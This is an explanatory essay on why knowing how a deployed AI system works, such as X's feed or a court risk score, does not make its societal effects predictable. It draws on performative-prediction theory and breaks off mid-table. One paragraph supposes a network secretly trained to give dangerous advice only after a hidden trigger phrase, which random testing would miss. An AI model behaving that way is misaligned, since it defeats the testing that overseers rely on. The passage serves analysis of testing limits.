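# Why understanding how a deployed AI system works does not make its societal effects predictable

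## What would it mean to understand a deployed AI system, and what would it mean to predict its effects?

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the laboratory already use or live under, such as the software that orders a social media feed, a chatbot, or a program that scores defendants for a court. Mechanistic transparency means knowing how such a system works: what the code does, which numbers the system has learned, and what its internal parts compute. A societal effect is a change in a population's beliefs, behaviour or welfare that comes from putting the system into use. Knowing how an AI system works often does not allow someone to predict its societal effects, whereas an engineer can use the drawings of a bridge to predict what load it will bear. The difficulty of interpreting neural networks is only part of the reason.

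On 31 March 2023, Twitter, which Elon Musk had recently bought and would soon rename X, published much of the source code behind its "For You" feed. Musk said in a post quoted in BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) that outsiders should be able to determine, "with reasonable accuracy", what the feed would probably show users. Researchers still had to run an experiment that summer to learn how the feed affected people's political views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one and surveyed them again about seven weeks later; 4,965 people finished. Turning the algorithm on moved some opinions in a conservative direction, while turning it off had no comparable effect.

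This case is not enough to conclude that openness does not work. Twitter withheld the training data and the model's learned weights, so a defender of openness could argue that a fuller release would have made the experiment unnecessary. Musk's test was also about what users would see, whereas the experiment measured what they came to think. The case therefore doesn't separate how much outsiders knew from what they were trying to predict. Separating the two requires some knowledge of how a feed works.

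### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicted engagement (the likes, replies, shares or viewing time an item will draw). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains these systems, which he thinks are simple to understand in outline and similar across platforms. When Twitter released the code for its recommender system, its engineers described the system in a blog post.

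The software first used fast, rough methods to pick out about 1,500 candidate tweets for each reader, because users posted roughly 500 million a day, far too many to score for everyone. On average, half of the finished timeline came from accounts the reader followed and half from accounts they didn't follow, largely because people with similar interests had engaged with the same posts.

A neural network with about 48 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then estimated ten probabilities for each candidate post, such as how likely this reader was to like it, reply to it or retweet it. The network learned to do this from records of what users had done before, not from engineers' rules about what makes a post worth replying to, and Twitter kept training it on new records as they came in.

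The system then adds the predictions up. If $P_k(u,p)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on post $p$, the post's score is

$$s(u,p)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(u,p)$$

where the engagement weights $w_k$ fix how much each kind of action counts. People at the company choose them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20. One with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34 and goes above it. If a reply counts only 1, the order flips, 0.11 against 0.07.

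In the 2025 version of the code, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited, filters run before and after the scoring to remove posts that are too old, that the reader has already seen or that other software has flagged as unsafe. The feed that X documented in 2026 has the same outline and uses a model based on the company's Grok language model to make the predictions.

The feed ranks posts by engagement because, as Narayanan explains, likes and replies give a usable signal when the software must pick a post for one person. A company may also care about revenue, user satisfaction and perhaps civic life, but none of these gives such a signal at that moment. The score therefore has no term for what a reader believes, including any opinions about the war in Ukraine that the feed may have affected in 2023.

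### Code, parameters, explanation

Mechanistic transparency comes in degrees, and published code is the lowest. Code shows which steps run, in what order, and on what kind of data, but much of the behaviour of a system that learns is not in the code. Writing about Twitter's code release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pointed out that the ranking comes from trained models, and that without them nobody outside can run the system to see what it recommends. He also thinks data matter far more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

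Having a system's parameters as well as its code provides more information than having the code alone. The parameters include the millions of numbers the network has learned and the settings that staff adjust by hand, such as the engagement weights. In a small example from Bekavac and Mayer, X's code multiplies the score of a post from an account the reader does not follow by a factor that defaults to 0.75, but the running system can override that default. Someone who has only the code can tell that the adjustment exists but not how large it is. With the parameters and the input data as well, they could run the system and observe its output.

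Running a system is different from explaining it. Interpretability research works out what the internal parts of a trained model represent and compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Where a person would carry digits, the network used a Fourier transform, a technique that breaks signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, even though they could inspect all of the network's parameters. They could not yet explain whole large models this well when the paper was written, and Sharkey and colleagues judged that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its goals.

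### From one output to a population

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Someone who understands a network can therefore, more or less by definition, predict its behaviour. But behaviour here means the network's output for a given input, and people also want to predict other things, such as its effects on society.

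The simplest prediction is about a single output, such as whether a particular post will appear first for a particular reader at a given moment. Anyone with the parameters and the inputs can make this prediction by running the software. A broader prediction covers behaviour across a stated range of inputs, such as that the feed will never show a violent video to a user under sixteen. This requires either a great many runs or an explanation that covers untested cases, which interpretability can help provide.

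Outcomes in a population are another matter. Will people who use the feed for a year come to distrust newspapers? Will politicians change how they write? The answers are not properties of the model. They depend on the model together with everyone who uses it, and no list of inputs drawn up in advance can stand in for those people, because they supply the inputs and change them as they go. Between the inside of a feed and an outcome of this kind lies a chain of causes:

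1. Internals: the code, the parameters and the mechanisms that training has produced.
2. Outputs: the scores that the internals assign to particular posts for particular readers.
3. Exposure: what people actually see, which also depends on what others have posted, whom they follow and how far they scroll.
4. Response: what people do, and what they come to think, after seeing it.
5. Aggregate outcome: what millions of responses amount to, including people's responses to one another.
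6. New training data: the record of all this, on which the company trains the next version of the internals.

Mechanistic transparency reveals a system's internals and, to anyone who has the inputs, its outputs. Once people are exposed to those outputs, the effects depend on how people respond, and they are not proportional to changes in the system. Narayanan illustrates this with a simulated post that spreads through a network as users reshare it. When he demoted the post, cutting the chance that a user would notice it by 10%, its reach hardly changed. A cut of 20% reduced its reach tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact figures, which come from a toy model, but the lesson applies beyond the model. Someone who knew the demotion rule perfectly but knew nothing about the network could not have predicted which result would follow.

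People also adapt to what the system rewards. In one of Narayanan's examples, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. A model then trained on the resulting posts and reactions learns from people whose behavior it helped to shape.

### Does openness bring foresight?

The case for expecting openness to make a system's effects predictable is stronger than the 2023 episode suggests. Musk claimed only that observers could work out what users would be shown, and an observer with the parameters and live data could probably do that. Knowing what a system rewards often helps predict later effects too. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread all over the site. Anybody who knew the objective and a little about people might have guessed this would happen. Narayanan, who doubts that outsiders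 can learn a great deal from code, drew a similar inference from Twitter's formula soon after its release. Signs of dislike carried a large weight, so users could improve their feeds by telling the software what they did not want. People who expect openness to allow prediction are betting that, with complete access, such inferences would add up to a forecast.

Facebook's experience counts against the bet. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum much like Twitter's, to favour friends and family over media and brands. According to Narayanan, who draws partly on documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company had realised by 2019 that posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach instead. Its staff had the code, the weights and the data, but they presumably lacked a full explanation of what the predictive model had learned,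 so the episode is not a clean test. Still, their mistake seems to have been mostly about how people would post and react, rather than about how the sum worked.

Scholars who study technology as a social phenomenon have long expected that understanding a system would not be enough to predict its effects. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticizes an argument behind many calls for transparency, which holds that observing a system leads to insight, and insight to the knowledge needed to govern it. The article sets out ten limits of that ideal. Several are more about politics than prediction. For instance, exposing a bad practice achieves little if the people responsible cannot be shamed. Others bear directly on prediction. People have to interact with a complex system to learn how it behaves in relation to its surroundings, because looking at its parts does not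 show this. And because these systems keep changing, even the full source code, training data and test data would give only a snapshot. Ananny and Crawford would rather people look across a system than inside it, considering the software, its users and the institutions around it together.

Their argument is conceptual, without measurements, and part of it may become outdated. They observe that engineers often cannot say why a learned model works, but interpretability research could eventually remove that limit. Their points about surroundings and change would still hold if it did.

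Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and labour markets, so ascribing it to a piece of software is an "abstraction error". Computer scientists abstract a system by describing only its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. The paper's main example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds. Judges, however, follow the score in some cases and ignore it in others. If a judge is biased in choosing which recommendations to override, the guarantee may not hold, even though every calculation inside the tool is correct.

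The same score can also change how the judge makes decisions. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to account for such changes the ripple effect trap. A judge may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or may resent a private company's intrusion into the courtroom, and either attitude may shift once the scores become routine. Studying how judges decided before they had the tool would therefore not be enough to predict how they will decide with it.

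Selbst and colleagues still see value in analysis. They advise designers to widen the boundary of the system to include at least one social element along with the software, such as the judge's decision. This advice gives some support to the other side, because if the problem is a missing description of people, perhaps someone could supply it.

One could object that every real case of openness has been partial. Twitter did not release its trained models, and nobody at Facebook had a complete explanation of the network that ranked its posts. Much of the argument from here on therefore assumes perfect transparency, meaning that an observer has the code, every parameter and a correct explanation of what each part computes. No real observer of a large system has this much. If even an observer with all of it cannot forecast opinions or markets, the missing knowledge is about the people who use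 the system, and better interpretability will not supply it.

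## Why does complete knowledge of a model leave its effects undetermined?

The problem that people react to forecasts is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity, and therefore the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts from Morgenstern's argument and adds two modern examples in which predictions have opposite effects. A video site that expects a visitor to like a video shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a clear road attracts drivers to it, and the road fills up.

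Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it is about. The term also refers to the theory of machine learning for such predictions, which began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2020. Its definitions let us state exactly what information an observer of the model lacks.

### The distribution map

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed population. For a bank, the population is its loan applicants, and its distribution $D$ gives how often each combination of features (income, debts) and outcome (repaid or defaulted) occurs. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss, the penalty for its error on a single case $z$. The model's risk is its average loss over the population:

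$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this number small, on the assumption that $D$ stays the same whichever $\theta$ the bank picks.

Perdomo and colleagues drop the assumption. If the bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. A different model would have led to different interest rates and a different pattern of defaults. They therefore replace the fixed $D$ with a function $D(\theta)$, the distribution map, which gives the data that the population produces after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The average loss on those data is the performative risk:

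$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, first for the model's own calculations, which anyone with the parameters can reproduce, and then for the population's response. $D(\theta)$ describes borrowers, the bank's staff and everybody else who reacts, although putting $\theta$ inside the brackets can make it look like a property of the model. It cannot be determined by reading the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that whoever chooses the model does not know $D(\theta)$, and an institution observes it for a particular $\theta$ only after deploying that $\theta$.

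### Two worlds with the same data

Complete knowledge of a model can leave much about its effects undetermined. Suppose a school district has a model with one parameter, $\theta$, the predicted share of pupils who will drop out, and the district announces this prediction every year. The current model has $\theta=0.4$, and 40% of pupils do drop out. The district is considering a new model with $\theta=0.6$.

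In world A, a gloomy forecast discourages teachers and pupils, and the true dropout rate becomes

$$r_A(\theta)=0.4+0.5(\theta-0.4)$$

In world B, a gloomy forecast alarms the district into paying for tutors, and the rate becomes

$$r_B(\theta)=0.4-0.5(\theta-0.4)$$

Both reactions are plausible. Psychologists have documented a "Pygmalion effect", in which high expectations improve pupils' performance, and some American school districts predict which students are at risk of not graduating so that they can help them.

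With $\theta=0.4$ both formulas give a dropout rate of 0.4, so the district's records would be identical in the two worlds. With the new model, $\theta=0.6$, the dropout rate rises to 0.5 in world A and falls to 0.3 in world B.

The model in this example is a single number that the district has published, so interpretability research would have nothing left to explain. Records on a million more pupils under the 0.4 forecast would make the 40% estimate more precise but leave the response to a 0.6 forecast as uncertain as before. The same holds for models of any size, because any two distribution maps that give the same distribution for the deployed model produce the same data, however much they differ for other models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that the available data in general "do not tell us anything" about how another model would perform once deployed.

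A person who knows schools might be able to guess which world this is, but they would be using knowledge of schools, not of the model. Past deployments can also help. If the district had announced 0.5 in an earlier year and nothing else had changed since, a dropout rate of 45% that year would point to world A, and a rate of 35% to world B. One extra observation is enough here only because both responses are straight lines. If the response can be curved, each past deployment fixes one point on the curve and leaves the rest unknown.

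An accurate forecast does not show the district which world it is in. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. In the school example, 0.4 is such a forecast in both worlds. The district could publish it every year, be right each time, and still learn nothing about how pupils would respond to a different number.

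Knowing how strongly people can respond would at least narrow the possibilities. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, roughly the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. For dropout it is just the difference between two rates, so the sensitivity is 0.5 in both worlds. An official who knew that figure could promise that the 0.6 forecast would bring a dropout rate between 0.3 and 0.5. The official still could not say whether dropout would rise or fall, and would have had to get the 0.5 from studying people in the first place.

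### Learning and steering

Suppose an institution is now using a model $\phi$ and thinks of replacing it with $\theta$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner rewrite the performative risk of the new model as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big]$$

This is a tautology, as they say, because the added terms cancel, but it usefully separates two ways of becoming good at prediction. The part before the bracket is the error the new model would make on the population as it is now. Reducing that error is learning, in the usual sense of fitting the data better. The bracket is the change in error that comes from the population's changing, and an institution that lowers its error this way is steering. Anyone with the new parameters and today's data can calculate the learning part, but not the steering part, because that depends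 on $D(\theta)$, the population that results from deploying the new model.

Consider the school district again and score its forecast by squared error, counting each dropout as 1 and each other pupil as 0. If the dropout rate is $r$, the average error is $r-2r\theta+\theta^2$, which is 0.24 for the current forecast. On today's pupils, a forecast of 0.6 would have an error of 0.28 in both worlds. Steering then takes off 0.02 in world A and adds 0.02 in world B, so the whole difference between the worlds is in the part that nobody can calculate from the model and the existing data. A forecast of zero brings out the difference more starkly:

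| Forecast $\theta$ | Error on today's pupils | Dropout rate, world A | Error after deployment, world A | Dropout rate, world B | Error after deployment, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (current) | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The forecast that nobody will drop out describes the current pupils poorly. In world A it is also false after the district announces it, because a fifth of pupils still drop out. Yet its error of 0.20 is lower than that of the perfectly accurate forecast the district started with. The error fell because the announcement changed the pupils into a group that is easier to predict, not because the district learned anything about them.

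World A's pupils happen to benefit from this, but a company that steers its customers may not help them. A video site could reduce its prediction error by learning what viewers like or by narrowing what they like, and its reports would show the same lower error either way. How far a firm can steer people like this depends on its power over them, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power.

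### If people respond only to outputs

Most people see a model's outputs, such as a loan offer, a route or a list of posts, but never its parameters. The first formulation of the theory let the population react to the exact parameter values, which makes some of the proofs easier. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic in most situations and quote earlier researchers who said it would suit a population made up mostly of data scientists. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead let the response depend on the model's prediction function $f_\theta$, the full mapping from inputs to outputs. The distribution map becomes $D(f_\theta)$, so two models that return the same outputs for the same inputs lead to the same data distribution.

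This assumption supports the mediation argument, so called because outputs mediate between the model and the public. Suppose two companies have networks that work completely differently inside but return the same output for every possible input. Users would see the same outputs from either network, so they would respond in the same way and the effects would be the same. A perfect explanation of a network's internals therefore cannot support a better forecast of its effects than a complete description of its behaviour. In the school example, a complete description of behaviour was not enough to predict the effects.

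The reasoning holds when people respond only to a system's outputs, but sometimes they also respond to how it works. Suppose a lender reveals that its network internally estimates each applicant's religion. Customers might leave in protest even if every loan offer was identical to a competitor's. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys more books after learning that a model of pupils' success uses the number of books at home. In both cases, disclosing how the system works changes the response an observer was trying to predict. Systems that keep training on new data, as X's feed does, are another exception. Two networks with the same outputs today can produce different outputs after the next update, because training adjusts their parameters, which already differed.

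A more serious difficulty is that nobody can try every input to a large model, so testing cannot give a "complete description of behaviour". Suppose networks P and Q give the same answers except on one input in 100 million, where Q gives dangerous advice. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 99% chance of missing the difference. If the public then sends Q a billion inputs of the same kind every day, it will give the dangerous advice about ten times a day. If someone trained Q to misbehave only after a long secret phrase, random testing would have practically no chance of finding the misbehaviour.

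Strictly speaking, the mediation argument still holds in this case, because P and Q have different outputs and it does not imply that their effects are the same. But it loses much of its practical force because it compares knowledge of the internals with a description that testing cannot provide. A researcher who understood Q's mechanisms might find the trigger and so learn something about Q's likely effects that no tester knew. Interpretability can therefore improve a forecast by revealing behaviour that testing misses. The researcher would still need to find out how often people will send the triggering input and what they will do with the advice, which cannot be learned from Q's mechanisms.

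### When past data reveal the response

If the missing knowledge is about people, records of how people behaved in the past might supply it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible for a restricted class of problems. In their setting a prediction about a person can change that person's outcome, but not anybody's features and not anybody else's outcome. The quantity they want is

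$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y\mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\,]$$

the average outcome $Y$ for people with features $x$ if someone were to set their prediction to $\hat y$. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a prediction that the person happened to receive. An analyst who knew $M$ could assess a new model before its launch by running it on people's features and looking up the outcomes that its predictions would bring about.

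To learn $M$, the analyst first needs to know what the old model predicted for each person, but ordinary datasets record only features and outcomes. Suppose each prediction shifts the outcome by $\alpha$ times its own value. A forecaster who learned only from features and outcomes under the old model will have an extra squared error under the new one, equal to $\alpha^2$ times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Better training cannot remove this error, because the relation between features and outcomes has changed.

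Recorded predictions are still not enough if the old model was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a lender's prediction is a risk index $x$, so that $\hat y=x$. The index and the prediction might contribute equally to defaults, which gives $0.5x+0.5\hat y$. Or a high prediction might prompt the lender to help, which gives $1.5x-0.5\hat y$. Under the old model both expressions equal $x$ for every borrower. These are worlds A and B again, even though the model now gives a different prediction at every level of risk. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions a deterministic model's data never determine $M$, if predictions affect outcomes at all.

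Randomness in the predictions solves the problem. If the lender adds noise to $\hat y$, borrowers with the same index receive different predictions, and differences in their default rates show the predictions' effect. The conclusions apply only to predictions the noisy system could have given, so a little noise supports inferences only about models similar to the old one. Some institutions already add noise to protect privacy, but others can't. A lender would have to set interest rates partly at random, which current regulation prohibits, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out.

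The effects of some deterministic models can also be estimated from data. When a model sorts people into classes, such as approved and refused, applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but receive different treatment. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off therefore measures the effect of the decision. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The estimate holds near the cut-off, and extending it to other applicants requires assuming that features and predictions have separate effects that add together.

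A complicated predictor can help in a similar way. Let the lender's prediction be $\hat y=x+x^2$. The first of the two expressions above becomes $x+0.5x^2$ and the second $x-0.5x^2$, so defaults curve upwards in one case and downwards in the other. An analyst who knows that the index itself has a linear effect on defaults can attribute the curve to the predictions and calculate their effect. In general, the predictor must be too complex for the direct relation between features and outcomes to reproduce, and again the effects must be additive. If the index's own effect is not linear, the analyst will wrongly attribute its curve to the predictions.

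Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran an experiment with American census data on income and simulated responses to predictions. When the old model was deterministic and linear, a method that used the recorded predictions did worse under a new model than one that ignored them, because it had attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. After the team added noise, made the predictor more complex or rounded its outputs, the same method did about as well as one trained on data from the new model's deployment. Because the responses were simulated, the experiment confirms the mathematics but can't show how often real institutions meet the conditions. They recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because conclusions about a very different model depend more on the assumptions.

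These results partly support the view that openness helps people foresee a model's effects. An analyst needs the old model's predictions, or the parameters and inputs needed to recompute them, and someone who knows the predictor can check whether it is noisy, discrete or complex. But access to the model does not provide variation in how people were treated, or a justification for assuming that effects are additive.

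The basic results do not cover social media feeds, where users influence one another. Changing the predictions for one user is then a different intervention from launching a new model for everyone, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave such spillovers to future work. For digital platforms, *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) instead follows consumption over time. It shows that a platform's effect on what people consume can be identified from observational data if consumption varies for external reasons and the algorithm responds to those variations in a suitable way. This condition is weaker than the usual requirement that similar people receive different treatment, but the analyst has to be confident that the reasons are in fact external.

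Finding out whether predictions affect outcomes at all can already require an experiment. Patients whom a hospital expects to die may receive palliative care instead of treatment, and more of them do die, but they were also sicker to begin with. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. For the simplest case they derive the number of people needed in each group:

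$$N=\frac{2\,\chi^2_\delta\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, $\bar\alpha$ is their average, and $\chi^2_\delta$ is 3.841 at the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives about 190 people per group if the rates are 40% and 50%, and about 18,500 if they are 40% and 41%. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. In medicine that number may be small, because few hospitals could ethically hand out prognoses at random.

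### Where the theory stands

According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most papers since 2020 have worked on stability, the condition in which retraining a model on the data it produces gives back the same model. Methods for computing confidence intervals when predictions change the data are much more recent. Some positive results also assume knowledge that an outside observer lacks. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025), for instance, the learner knows what type of shift a deployed model will cause, though not the original data distribution.

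Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, assume much less, only that the response is continuous. They ask how far an institution can rely on a trial with part of a population when the rest will also react to the predictions. In one of their cases, a German employment service tries out a model in Bavaria that identifies people at risk of long-term unemployment, who are then more likely to get a place on a training programme. In the worst case, the trial group's reactions make the predictions come true while the wider population's reactions make them false, so the model performs better in the trial than it will afterwards. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. The limits become looser as more people receive training because of the predictions, so the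 more an agency changes a population, the weaker its guarantees about what it has learned from it.

This literature contains almost no real distribution maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected one by deploying a series of models and recording what followed. Such a dataset would cover only the models that someone had tried, it could be expensive or unethical to gather, and borrowers might take years to adjust to each new lending model. Researchers usually take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality* and likewise found that many proposed methods had been demonstrated only in theory or on synthetic data. The proofs that a response can be undetermined do not depend on real data, but the literature offers little evidence about how large or varied responses are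 in practice, and so about how often the uncertainty matters.

The formalism also simplifies time. In its basic form, the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before it, and the data settle after an unspecified delay. Later versions let the outcome depend on the population's previous state as well, which is more realistic and gives an observer one more thing to find out. Kehrenberg and colleagues also criticise the field's definition as too broad. It includes election forecasts that sway voters, but they would not want a pollster to build a model of voters' reactions and optimise against it, even if the forecast became more accurate. They suggest narrowing the definition to problems that the field's methods suit.

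Finally, performative risk measures an institution's prediction error, which may have little to do with anyone's welfare. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hurricane forecast, which can save many lives yet has almost no performative impact in their sense, because it does not change the storm's path. The forecast could count as performative if the outcome of interest were instead the number of people in the storm's path, which it does change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that an auditor could likewise replace the predicted outcome with a measure of social benefit, and the same conditions would determine whether past data reveal the effect. The auditor would then need records of that benefit. For a feed, this could mean regularly asking users what they believe, which the company does not need to do to rank posts.

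## If people's responses were known as well, could the effects be calculated?

If the missing knowledge is about people, the natural remedy is to add a model of society to the model of the software. With a model that gave the public's response to every possible system, the school district would know the effects of a gloomier dropout forecast before publishing it, and a platform's auditor could look up the consequences of a new ranking formula. Long before anyone trained a neural network, economists asked whether such knowledge would be enough.

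### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Morgenstern objected that public economic forecasts falsify themselves by changing what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that he thought this applied to social events in general but not to natural ones. Announcing an eclipse, for example, doesn't change when it happens. In 1935 he added a second objection, which *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) translates from the German. He argued that economic processes depend on one another so closely that to foresee any part of them, however small, one would have to foresee all the rest. If so, a model of society would have to cover all of it to predict any part.

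To answer the first objection, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which don't influence events, from public ones, which do. A public forecaster has to find a number that will still be right after people have heard it. Herbert Simon, who published the same result that year, used the example of elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

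Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published poll showed a tie, and loses a fifth of a point for every point by which the poll puts her above 50%. If $\hat y$ is the published figure, the result is

$$R(\hat y)=0.6-0.2(\hat y-0.5)$$

Suppose a pollster's published forecast affects how people vote. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 58%, and if the pollster publishes 58%, she gets 58.4%. Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of 58.3% would be correct.

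The 1954 theorem guarantees such a number for any continuous response, meaning one without jumps. The difference between the outcome and the forecast that causes it is $R(\hat y)-\hat y$. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at least 0 when the forecast is 0 and at most 0 when the forecast is 1. Since the response has no jumps, the difference must equal 0 for some forecast from 0 to 1. That forecast, called a fixed point, matches the outcome it causes.

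The proof does not locate the fixed point. If the underdog effect were twice as strong, the right figure to publish would be 57.1% instead of 58.3%, and the pollster could not choose between them without knowing how voters respond. Prediction therefore still requires a model of how people respond, but the 1954 result shows that Morgenstern's first objection is no obstacle to somebody who has one. An auditor of a feed is in an easier position than the pollster because she can keep her forecast of the feed's effects private. Only the feed's own predictions are public in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, because they determine what users see.

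The theorem helped start a revolution in economics. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces a line from it to John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the predictions of the economist's model. Modigliani and Simon both thought poorly of that theory, though. The same history reports Richard Henshel's objection that the theorem rarely applies, because the assumption of continuous responses misdescribes social life. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when a public prediction draws on more than a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

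Abrupt changes in how people respond to a forecast can make an accurate public forecast impossible. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain to happen if the published probability is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise, so no single published probability can be accurate. But someone who knows this rule and keeps their own forecast private can correctly predict every outcome from the published number.

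A public forecaster can deal with a jump in people's response by choosing at random which forecast to publish. If she announces 49% half the time and 50% half the time, her forecasts average 49.5% and the event happens in half the cases. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) turns this into a general method. The forecaster publishes predictions, observes what follows and adjusts. She doesn't need to know the response in advance or assume that it is continuous. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, meaning roughly that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many observations cut it to about a tenth. The method assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's features and prediction, so it doesn't cover cases where people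 influence one another.

Perdomo also proves that forecasts can come true and still be poor. In the extreme case, the dropout rate always equals whatever rate the district announces, so every announcement is calibrated. But if the district announces 50%, whether a given pupil will drop out is as uncertain as a coin toss, while if it announces zero, the forecast is exactly right for every pupil. The district is choosing the dropout rate in this case, and its record of accuracy doesn't show whether it chose well.

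### Retraining on the results

Companies usually deploy a model, collect the data that follows and train the next version on it, rather than solving for a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles on a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it produces.

Their theorem combines the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ of the distribution map with two numbers that describe the loss. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and a sharply curved loss holds the best fit in place when the data move. If

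$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

there is exactly one stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After $k$ rounds the distance that remains is at most

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

The proof compares two models. Their data can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models, so retraining produces two new models that are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the old ones. If that factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together.

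For half the squared error, $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ equal 1, so retraining converges if the sensitivity is below 1. In the school district example, the best forecast for next year, judged by this year's data, is this year's dropout rate. In world A, where gloomy forecasts discourage people, the rate is $0.2+0.5\theta$ and the sensitivity is 0.5. In a third world, gloomy forecasts set off a very strong rescue effort, so the rate is $0.88-1.2\theta$ and the sensitivity is 1.2. A forecast of 0.4 is stable in both worlds.

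| Times retrained | Forecast if the rate is $0.2+0.5\theta$ | Forecast if the rate is $0.88-1.2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.607 |

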